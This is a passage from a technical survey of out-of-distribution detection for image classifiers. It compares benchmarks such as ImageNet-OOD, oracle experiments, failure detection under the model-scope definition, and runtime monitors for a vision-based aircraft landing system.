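These results are for the networks of 2018, but a similar problem later appeared with outlier exposure, which trains the classifier itself on extra images. Wang and colleagues found that it achieved nearly perfect scores on the small OOD tests and the best results on the open-set tests, but performed poorly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They attributed much of the earlier success to the extra training images being close to the OOD test images in the network's feature space. Collecting extra images that cover the possible shifts is difficult for a dataset as varied as ImageNet.

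### Both traditions on common ground

Wang and colleagues tested methods from both traditions on both kinds of benchmark and found that methods that do well on one tend to do well on the other. This supports the view that the two fields study much the same problem, but a method could do well on both kinds of benchmark by responding to different things in each.

Two of the most consistent scores were the maximum logit and the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. In the cat-and-dog example, the dog photograph had logits of 4 and 1 and the aeroplane had −4 and −7. Softmax gave both images a probability of 0.95 for "dog", but their maximum logits are 4 and −4 and their energy scores are about 4.05 and −3.95, so either score separates them.

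Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the length of the feature vector. Familiar images tend to produce longer feature vectors and therefore larger logits, and softmax discards part of that information.

They then built larger tests that separate the two kinds of shift. The tests for semantic shift use new classes from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection from which the 1,000 standard classes (ImageNet-1K) were taken. The tests for covariate shift use corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of the standard classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) had already made the same separation in *ImageNet-OOD* to test which kind of shift detectors react to more strongly.

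### New objects in familiar-looking photographs

Classes from ImageNet-21K are convenient unknowns because their photographs were collected in the same way as those in ImageNet-1K. But many of its roughly 21,000 classes overlap with the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky removed the ambiguous ones in several steps, using WordNet, the tree of concepts from which ImageNet takes its labels.

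They began by excluding the 1,000 standard classes and everything above or below them in the tree. "Frozen dessert", for example, was excluded because it includes the standard class "ice cream". They then excluded all living things, because their place in the tree is inconsistent. Photographs labelled "herbivore" can show cattle, a standard class, but the tree does not connect the two.

A network trained only to distinguish dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to distinguish animals from vehicles, and a cat is then arguably a familiar animal with a new appearance. To avoid such cases, the researchers also replaced each standard class with the most general category that still separates it from the others, and excluded everything in that category.

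Some remaining classes looked alike even though their labels were unrelated in the tree. Nearly every photograph of an "aqualung" shows a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is a standard class. The researchers spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand and another 6 hours removing mislabelled images. The finished dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

The experiments tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average AUROC for seven of the detectors. In the last column, the ID images are sketches of the training classes, so a detector of new classes should still rate them as more familiar than the OOD photographs.

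| Score | Standard photographs against OpenImage-O | Standard photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches of standard classes against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 |
| ViM (features and logits combined) | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ASH-B (most activations removed) | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |
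| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

On OpenImage-O, a hand-checked set of new objects from a different source, ASH-B beats maximum softmax probability by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, where the photographs resemble the training data in style, that advantage disappears, and no detector in the study beats maximum softmax probability by more than 0.9 points. Every score in the last column is below 0.5, which means the detectors usually rated a sketch of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of an unknown one. They would therefore tend to flag the cartoon cat before a photograph of an unfamiliar object.

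Sketches are a drastic change, so this comparison alone could not show that detectors are generally more sensitive to covariate shift. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore tried to compare shifts of equal size. They measured each image's distance from the nearest standard photograph, using features from a separate network trained without labels on other images. They divided ImageNet-OOD and a set of artistic renditions into 100 groups each by this distance. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct (a method that clips unusually large activations) detected the renditions better than the new objects. The distances depend on the separate network's features, so another network might match the groups differently.

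Enlarging a photograph of an ostrich shows the effect. The classifier recognized the ostrich before and after the zoom, and its confidence fell only from almost 100% to 98%. Before the zoom, all the scores ranked the photograph above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Afterwards, softmax still ranked it above 95.3% of them, but energy ranked it above 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%.

They also applied the detectors to five networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so one would expect an AUROC near 0.5 on any dataset. The detectors stayed near 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but they scored blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy photographs and artistic renditions as familiar. Blur and noise alter the numbers inside a network whether or not it has been trained, which changes the scores.

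Together, these experiments give good evidence that many detectors react strongly to style and image quality, at least with convolutional networks. They don't cover the hardest semantic cases, such as a fox given to a dog classifier, because the dataset excludes living things.

The maximum logit's small gain over softmax on ImageNet-OOD unexpectedly came from ranking misclassified ID photographs higher, not from ranking the new objects lower. This would be a drawback for anyone who wanted the detector to catch wrong answers.

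### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not solve the problem, because the detectors do not measure whether an image came from another distribution. A feature-based score measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and a softmax score measures how unsure the model is about which label to choose. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and these may not separate those classes from other inputs.

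In one experiment, a network trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 was given dogs as OOD images. The Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks by features that dogs share, and its cat and dog features overlapped heavily. With only three classes, this is an extreme case, but it shows that a difference obvious to a person may be missing from the network's features.

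#### The oracle experiment

Li and colleagues built an "oracle" to test how much information the features of larger networks contain about whether an input is OOD. They used three OOD datasets (ImageNet-OOD, textures, and plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist) and four networks trained on ImageNet-1K. For each pairing of network and dataset, they trained a linear classifier on features labelled "ID" or "OOD" and tested it on features it had not seen. A real detector never receives such labels, so they argue that if the oracle cannot separate the two groups, no detector that uses those features can.

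The oracle made clear errors on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call the gap between its AUROC and 1 "irreducible error". "Irreducible" is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot, and earlier layers of the network may retain information that the last features have lost.

The oracle also did better than the real detectors, so the features often contain information those detectors fail to use. To see why, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to ID and OOD features together. They kept between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. Keeping only these directions raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average.

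The gain from selecting directions depends on knowing the OOD data. Directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist. The Mahalanobis distance normally adds up departures in every direction, so many irrelevant ones can mask a few informative ones. Without examples of the OOD images, a developer doesn't know which directions to keep.

*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, makes a similar comparison across five tasks. In three of them, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels had an average AUROC of about 0.5, so it found no usable signal in the features. In the other two it reached 0.60, nearly 0.08 above the detectors' average. Better ways of scoring the same features could help with those two tasks, but the other three would need different features.

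#### Uncertainty about the label

Softmax scores can also be low for familiar images. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the standard classes, so more than one label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues used softmax scores to separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A network can also be confident about an unfamiliar image. On pictures of striped textures, all the softmax and other logit-based scores they tried performed close to chance.

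One of their examples is less convincing. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI, at a threshold that accepted 95% of the examples from its own dataset. But SNLI has the same kind of question and the same labels. Arora and colleagues had found softmax similarly weak at telling these datasets apart, and their classifier's accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 80.4% between the two. Accepting most of the SNLI examples is an error only if the detector is meant to detect a change of source.

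#### Common repairs

Li and colleagues also tried several proposed remedies. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines and added a third class, "OOD", with photographs of cups and skyscrapers. The network classified bottles and cans as OOD, since these resemble the cups, but it often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the porcupines. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure improved detection on most tests with new classes. It also lowered accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than ten points, because it trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images.

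Another remedy is to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to determine the model's parameters and shrinks as more training data is added. In an experiment with images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made OOD detection worse, even though the unfamiliar images were no less unfamiliar.

The oracle's error fell slowly as networks got larger. With the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on a very large collection of web images, the error was still more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

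### An audit and a partial confirmation

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, discusses Li and colleagues' argument and calls the two sets of findings complementary. The work began when a detector appeared to fail on a collection of scanned documents. With memos as the OOD class, its AUROC was 0.326, which means that it usually rated memos as more familiar than the ID documents. The test was flawed because memos were among the classes the network had trained on, and the detector had used them to learn what was familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

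Correcting faulty benchmarks therefore removes some poor results. But in 19 settings without this mistake, a linear classifier trained with the OOD labels had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without the labels matched it. The gap was small for memos, where the labelled classifier reached 0.985 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.937. For newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, the labelled classifier reached 0.882, while the detectors ranged from 0.51 to 0.60.

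### Where detectors do well

Detectors can't be relied on to match an oracle, but they can still do well on many kinds of input. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) tests a detector that works alongside a network that outlines lung tumours in CT scans. The detector easily caught scans of the kidneys and pancreas. Even among scans in which the network had marked only a small region as tumour, the detector missed none of the 33 kidney scans and none of the 27 pancreas scans. The anatomy in these scans is so different from that of the lungs that the detector doesn't need finely tuned features to catch it.

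Networks trained on large, general datasets have also improved the detection of subtler differences. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that detectors using the features of recent image and language models perform well without class labels. With the best of these models, simple and elaborate detectors performed almost equally well. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses CLIP, which matches images to text, and reports an average AUROC of 0.938 over four OOD datasets, and 0.995 on iNaturalist.

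*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors with a strong classifier, EVA02-L, on 15 OOD datasets, using ImageNet-1K as ID, and reported the best detector for each dataset. The missed-detection rates below are for thresholds that accept 95% of ID images.

| OOD images | Best AUROC | Lowest rate of missed detections |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 0.998 | 1.2% |
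| NINCO, a hand-checked set of new classes | 0.967 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 0.962 | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 0.842 | 65.0% |

The result on ImageNet-OOD is far above the best detector's average of 0.807 in the 2023 study. It also exceeds the limit that Li and colleagues estimated for DINOv2 with their oracle, so the limit does not apply to every network. However, EVA02-L had trained on labelled images from ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's classes, so it is doubtful that those classes were new to it.

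The last row is a dataset that Rozumnyi and colleagues built from mistakes in ImageNet-1K. An earlier project had rechecked all 50,000 validation images and found 2,597 that its annotators could not assign to any standard class. For the new dataset, two people examined each of these, and a third helped settle disagreements. They kept 655 images that clearly show something outside the standard classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which had been labelled "electric ray".

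These images went through the same collection process as the ID images, so differences in style can give a detector little help. They are also unusually confusing, because each had already been mistaken for a member of a standard class. The drop from 0.962 to 0.842 probably reflects both causes, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

A further test on the same images, close to another oracle experiment, used SigLIP 2, a model that, like CLIP, compares images with text. When the detector used only the names of the standard classes, it missed 71.8% of the OOD images. The researchers then asked a language model for close relatives of each standard class and added those names, so that the detector could flag images that matched them better than the standard names. The miss rate fell to 51.3%, and to 6.0% when the researchers instead supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects.

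Here too, the features contain most of what the detector needs, but it lacks information about the unfamiliar classes. Even names generated without seeing the OOD images removed more than a quarter of the original errors, so a reasonable guess about which classes might appear can recover part of the difference between an ordinary detector and an oracle.

### The match between detector and network

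Detectors respond to different things even on the same network. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports results for a standard ResNet-50 in which the Mahalanobis distance does better than maximum softmax probability on textures (AUROC 0.898 against 0.824) but worse on iNaturalist (0.637 against 0.884).

A detector's performance also depends on how the network was trained. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that shared the same design and training images but used different training methods. The kind of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular combination of network and detector explained another 21%. No detector was best throughout. Several detectors performed at or near their best on the ordinary ResNet-50 that researchers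 usually use to develop them.

The study also supports part of Li and colleagues' criticism of softmax scores. Maximum softmax probability had an average AUROC of 0.907 when the network classified the ID images correctly and 0.677 when it misclassified them. GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers of the network, averaged 0.897 in both cases. Mistaking a difficult familiar image for an unfamiliar one is therefore a weakness of particular scores, which other detectors built on the same classifier can avoid.

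Developers may be able to choose a suitable detector without OOD examples. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured how tightly a network's features cluster by class and how well the clusters line up with its final layer. They used these measurements on training data to predict a shortlist of detectors for a new network. The best detector on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best available result than the strongest single detector did when used everywhere.

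They also found that keeping only the main directions of the training features improved many detectors on convolutional networks. At least some improvement of this kind is therefore possible without OOD data, which Li and colleagues had needed to choose the directions for their gain of more than ten points.

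## Should a detector flag unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

The cat-and-dog classifier labels the ordinary cat photograph "dog", even though the photograph looks just like the ones it was trained on. The cartoon cat looks like none of them, but the classifier may still label it correctly. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should accept the photograph and flag the cartoon. A user who wants to know which answers to trust would want the photograph flagged, and the cartoon accepted if its label is correct.

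Failure detection, also called failure prediction or misclassification detection, is the task of flagging inputs that the model gets wrong, wherever they come from. The table compares it with new-class detection and with a detector that flags every change of source or style.

| Image and the model's answer | New-class detection | Detection of any shift | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat, labelled "dog" | accept | accept | flag |
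| Cartoon cat, labelled "cat" | accept | flag | accept |
| Cartoon cat, labelled "dog" | accept | flag | flag |
| Fox, labelled "dog" | flag | flag | flag |

All three agree only on the fox, because a classifier with no label for foxes cannot be right about one.

### Model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should look for wrong answers. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

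$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x\in\mathcal{X}\mid f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ contains all possible inputs, and $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer for input $x$. A perfect monitor accepts every input in $\mathcal{D}_f$ and flags all others, which Guérin and colleagues call out-of-model-scope detection. Li and colleagues criticize detectors for not measuring whether an input came from another distribution, but Guérin and colleagues think measuring that is the wrong goal for a safety monitor.

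Model scope depends on the particular model. A second network trained on the same photographs might label the misread cat correctly, so the image would be inside its scope but outside the first network's. The image's resemblance to the training data doesn't depend on which network is used.

A model's scope, meaning the inputs it gets right, can differ from the set of ID inputs. Even a perfect OOD detector can therefore reject an OOD input that the model gets right or accept an ID input that the model gets wrong.

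Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say exactly where OOD begins. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and finally 37.9%. No step is an obvious place to draw the line, while each answer is either right or wrong. However, they also ask whether one badly washed-out picture of a dog should keep its label. The true answer $\Omega(x)$ is in doubt for such images, so the boundary of model scope is also unclear.

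### Errors that a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues tested how much the two goals differ in practice, using three ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN. They paired each with nine OOD datasets. Three contained new classes, three brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a network fail. They tested two network designs on each of the 27 pairs, for a total of 54 test cases.

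The testers knew which images were OOD, so they simulated a detector that flagged all of them and no others. In the median new-class case, this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It missed a larger share with altered and adversarial images, where it also flagged many images that the classifier had labeled correctly.

All the missed errors were on ID images, so the share of errors missed depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a classifier is 93.7% accurate on ID images and receives 10,000 of them, along with 10,000 images of new classes. It makes 630 errors on the ID images and 10,000 on the others, so a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. If only 100 of every 10,000 inputs show new classes, the classifier makes about 624 errors on the other 9,900. The same detector then catches 100 of 724 errors, or 14%. The 7% figure could therefore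 greatly understate the problem for a system that rarely receives images of new classes.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that their ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch OOD images or the classifier's errors. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags any input whose features fall outside them. It caught the largest share of the errors but not the largest share of OOD images.

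A developer who wants to flag wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs should also build the detector differently. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these often had unusual features that stretched the boxes. Leaving misclassified images out when drawing the boxes raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of flags that were correct stayed at 68%.

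### Why one score cannot be best at both

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, compare the best possible rule for each task. For failure detection, let a wrong answer cost 1 and a rejection cost $c$, a number between 0 and 1. Accepting the most probable label $y$ has an expected cost of one minus its probability, so the best rule, known as Chow's rule, accepts an input when

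$$\max_{y}P(y\mid x)\ge 1-c$$

For OOD detection, let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are ID. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best rule is a threshold on the likelihood ratio, here with the ID density on top. It accepts an input when

$$\frac{p(x\mid \text{in})}{p(x\mid \text{out})}>\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Chow's rule depends on how clearly the input belongs to one known class, while the OOD rule uses how much more likely the input is under the ID source than under the OOD source.

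Suppose a single feature distinguishes cats from dogs. Its values follow a bell curve centred on −2 for cats and 2 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and the two animals are equally common. With a rejection cost of 0.1, Chow's rule flags inputs between −0.55 and 0.55, where both animals are less than 90% likely. Now suppose half of all inputs are OOD and spread evenly between −10 and 10. The OOD rule flags an entirely separate set of inputs, those between 3.66 and 10 from zero in either direction, where the ID density is below the OOD density of 0.05.

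If an input at 5 is one of the two animals, it is almost certainly a dog, so Chow's rule accepts it, but the OOD rule flags it. If the two curves were centred on −3 and 3, the OOD rule, like Chow's rule, would flag the gap between them. Zhu and colleagues say this kind of overlap is why maximum softmax probability is a strong baseline for both tasks.

Even the best failure detector misses some errors. In the example, a cat with a feature value of 1 is assigned a 98% probability of being a dog, and no rule that uses only this feature can identify it as a cat. Chow's rule catches about three quarters of the errors, but about three quarters of the answers it flags are correct.

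Zhu and colleagues then tested how well popular OOD scores separate right from wrong answers on familiar images. The AUROC here is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one. The table gives the results for one network design, ResNet-110.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.901 | 0.849 |
| Maximum logit | 0.850 | 0.777 |
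| Energy | 0.847 | 0.768 |
| ReAct | 0.799 | 0.749 |
| ODIN | 0.795 | 0.690 |

All five scores use the same trained network, so differences in network accuracy cannot explain the gaps. The two other network designs and larger networks trained on ImageNet gave the same general result.

The energy score shows how this can happen. The dog photograph with logits of 4 and 1 had a softmax probability of 0.95 and an energy score of about 4.05. An animal with strong features of both classes might have logits of 6 and 5.5. Its softmax probability is lower, at 0.62, but its energy score is higher, at 6.47, so the detector would treat the doubtful case as more familiar. That is reasonable for detecting new classes, since the animal resembles the known ones, but unhelpful for finding mistakes.

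Many calibration methods, which adjust a model's probabilities to match how often it is right, did not help either. A model that is right 94% of the time and always reports 94% confidence is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Label smoothing, a training method that discourages extreme probabilities, lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.901 to 0.814.

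Zhu and colleagues trained networks to reach "flat minima", settings at which small changes to a network's weights hardly affect its performance. They report that this improved failure detection and also gave strong results on standard OOD tests. Training can therefore improve both abilities, even though the best rules for using the network's outputs differ for each task.

### Testing detectors on the classifier's mistakes

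Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that many OOD researchers promise to catch a classifier's failures and then test something else. The usual test labels every image as an inlier or an outlier, regardless of the classifier's prediction. If a detector flags an inlier that the classifier got wrong, such as a misclassified cat, the test counts this as a false alarm.

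In earlier tests of failure detection, a method could also look better by adding mistakes that are easy to detect. This was possible because some methods change the classifier as well as the confidence score, and changing the classifier changes which mistakes it makes. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which takes the classifier's accuracy into account. AURC is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds.

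Suppose a model answers four questions and gets one wrong, and we accept its answers in order from most to least confident. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the error rates after accepting one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and their average is about 0.06. If the wrong answer has the highest confidence, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is 0.52. A more accurate classifier also lowers the average, because there are fewer errors to accept.

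They compared methods from several research fields on six ID datasets, including tissue images and photographs from wildlife cameras. The shifts included image corruptions, new classes and new sub-classes, such as a kind of ape missing from the training data of a classifier with the label "ape". The table shows the AURC, as a percentage (lower is better), for a vision transformer, a type of network, on CIFAR-100. For the tests with new classes, they left out the classifier's mistakes on ID images.

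| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| New sub-classes of known classes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| Corrupted images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| House numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |

Across all the datasets, no published method beat the softmax baselines over the whole range of failures. Jaeger and colleagues report that OOD methods were best when the new classes were very different from the known ones, but lost this advantage when the classes were more similar. But in their table, the Mahalanobis distance also does better on CIFAR-10, which they count as a similar dataset, and worse on house numbers.

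Rounding put the softmax baseline at a disadvantage. Computers usually store softmax probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds many high ones to exactly 1, so right and wrong answers get the same score. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, using 64 bits raised the AUROC for failure detection from 0.859 to 0.949. Some published comparisons may therefore have understated how well softmax works.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also judge inputs by whether the deployed model can predict them correctly. They kept the name "OOD detection", so readers cannot tell from that name alone whether a paper's detector is meant to flag unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers.

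Which detector is better can depend on the goal. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, GRAM gave misclassified ID images scores as high as those of correctly classified ones, while softmax gave them much lower scores. GRAM is preferable if the detector should flag only unfamiliar inputs, and softmax if it should flag wrong answers.

### Reasons to flag unfamiliar inputs anyway

Some users want to collect unfamiliar inputs so that a system can learn from them later. Yang and colleagues mention planetary exploration as one such use. In a related task, open-world recognition, the system repeatedly detects new kinds of object, labels them as new classes and learns them. The developer of the cat-and-dog classifier might collect foxes this way to add a third class. A failure detector would mix the foxes with misclassified cats, which call for better training on the existing classes.

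Failure detection has no meaning when there is no classifier, because there are no predictions that could be wrong. Jaeger and colleagues accept inlier and outlier labels for anomaly detection in this case, where the data may also have no class labels.

Failure detection is also hard to check once a system is in use. Guérin and colleagues point out that testers can easily compare a model's predictions with a benchmark's labels. A deployed system has no such labels, so someone has to supply the true answers before anyone can count its errors. By contrast, an operator may know without inspecting the images that they come from a new camera or hospital. The failure labels also change whenever the developer retrains the model, because the new version makes different mistakes.

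A developer may not want to use a model's answer even when it is correct. Yang and colleagues' second definition gives two grounds, that a model "cannot or does not want to generalize", and only the first resembles model scope. A hospital might reject scans from an untested machine even if the model would answer correctly for most of them. Yang and colleagues also mention privacy as a reason for such a policy.

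A model can also be right by luck. If cats and dogs are equally common, random guesses between them are right half the time, even on photographs too blurred to identify. Model scope includes those correct guesses, although the model has no sound basis for them.

Valentin's thesis defines an input as in-distribution if a true answer exists, the models' estimates of their own uncertainty are reliable, and models trained in slightly different ways give similar answers. His example is a runway photograph with an eagle in one corner. No training image contained an eagle, but a landing system should still find the runway, and under this definition the photograph can count as in-distribution. However, he warns that similar models may agree on a wrong answer when an input is far from their training data.

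### The operational design domain

Aviation engineers have to consider both kinds of warning. In vision-based landing, software locates the runway in a camera image and uses that location to work out where the aircraft is. An undetected error could result in a wrong position for the aircraft, while frequent false alarms would make the system useless.

These engineers also use a third standard, the operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving for the conditions under which a system is meant to work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition in 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It covers the conditions under which an AI component is "specifically designed to function as intended", including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day.

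Engineers can write an ODD before they have any data. For the landing system, Dario and colleagues require the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within set limits on its angles. The runway must have its usual markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain. They found that 36% of the 12,212 computer-generated images in an existing training set fell outside the limits on position and angle. If a model were trained on the whole set, some inputs from outside its intended conditions of use would therefore resemble its training data.

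Dario and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2022 paper that defined model scope, propose a separate monitor for each standard:

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles with other sensors.
- The OOD monitor looks only at the image, and flags unusual brightness, saturation, edges or randomness in the pixels.
- The model-scope monitor looks at features inside the network, and flags those outside boxes drawn around the features of correct detections.

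They tested these monitors with a network that draws a box around the runway. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. Model scope therefore depends on the chosen tolerance, since a looser limit would count some of the wrong answers as correct. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images of runways not used in training.

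| Monitor | Errors caught, % of all images | Correct answers rejected, % of all images | Share of flags that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 24% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it. Flagging images at random would give a share of about 20%, so the ODD and OOD monitors were barely better than chance at picking out errors. The model-scope monitor was clearly better. Together, the three caught about half of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct answers. Dario and colleagues see the monitors as complementary because they caught more errors together than separately. This is weak evidence, because monitors that flag different images at random would also catch more errors together.

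The results were very different on corrupted images. With the strongest random noise, the network made errors on 81.6% of images, and the OOD monitor caught all the errors by rejecting every image. The model-scope monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. The network was wrong on just 36% of the images this monitor flagged, so flagging images at random would have done better. A monitor that depends on the network's features can fail when the network does.

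With the mildest noise, however, the OOD monitor rejected almost every image, even though the network was still right on 68% of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable if such corruptions are rare, but conclude that current monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

The experiment also shows that the three standards are hard to keep apart. Fog lies outside the experiment's ODD, but the images' metadata did not record the weather, so the experiment used artificial fog to test the OOD and model-scope monitors.

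### A second meaning of "out of model scope"

Guérin and colleagues stressed that OOD detection and out-of-model-scope detection are ways to evaluate a monitor, not types of monitor, so the same score can be tested both ways. Dario and colleagues later kept the definition of model scope but sorted monitors by the information they use. Under this scheme, any monitor that uses the network's features or outputs is a model-scope monitor. This includes maximum softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance, which were both introduced as ways to detect OOD inputs.

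Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) define the term differently in a second paper on vision-based landing, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They call an input out-of-model-scope if the network's internal features lack the task-relevant structure needed for its prediction. They present the notion as new and do not cite Guérin and colleagues.

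They start from the same EASA guidance. According to Valentin and colleagues, it lists three things to monitor while a system runs: the model's input, its output and its "situation representation", which they take to mean the features a network computes between input and output. Both landing papers treat "model scope" as a researchers' term, not EASA's.

Their network predicts the positions of four points on the runway, such as its corners. They broke its features down into 512 recurring patterns. The runway images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite pictures. They classed patterns that appeared about equally often in all four sources as "content" (runway edges, for example) and the rest as "style" (a colour palette, for example). The network's predictions relied mostly on content, which received 82% of the total weight.

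The monitor checks which patterns are present. Using only about 34 patterns, it separated images with a runway from images cropped to exclude it, with an AUROC of 0.96. It learned from examples of both kinds, although Valentin's thesis had required that such a detector be built without labelled OOD examples. The thesis also gave five conditions that an in-distribution input should meet, one of which was that all necessary features are present. The 2026 paper uses a similar condition to define model scope.

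The definitions give different answers for the same images.

| Image and prediction | Guérin and colleagues | Dario and colleagues | Valentin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear runway, put in the wrong place | outside | outside | inside, if the network found the runway's features |
| A runway in fog, put in the right place | inside | outside, because the ODD excludes fog | inside, if the network found the runway's features |
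| No runway, but the network still predicts four points | outside | outside, because the ODD requires a visible runway | outside |

The first row matters most for safety. Valentin and colleagues note that an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. Their network's median error was 1.9 pixels, but the average was 4.4 because it made much larger errors on some images where the runway was partly hidden or out of frame. They tested whether the monitor detects a missing runway, but not whether it flags these large errors.

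## What does "in-distribution" mean for a model pretrained on web data?

The cat-and-dog classifier learned only from photographs its developer collected. Many developers now start with a model that has already learned from a large general dataset, called its pretraining data, and adapt it to their task. CLIP, which matches images to text, learned from 400 million captioned images from the web.

Pretraining on web data undermines the simplest definition of in-distribution, which is that an input comes from the same distribution as the training data. A web-scale corpus contains foxes, aeroplanes and cartoon cats, so few of the things a tester would call novel are new to the model. Outsiders often can't check what a corpus contains, because developers leave many pretraining corpora undisclosed or only partly documented (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for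 Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*).

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) raises the question of what "distribution shift" should mean for a model that already contains so much information. Researchers have defined "in-distribution" relative to at least five things: the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data, a list of classes supplied by the user, whatever the model has learned well, and the normal traffic of one deployment.

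### The pretraining data of image models

The most literal choice is to keep the old definition and count the whole pretraining corpus as training data. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) does this for large language models, defining OOD samples as user inputs that deviate significantly from the training data.

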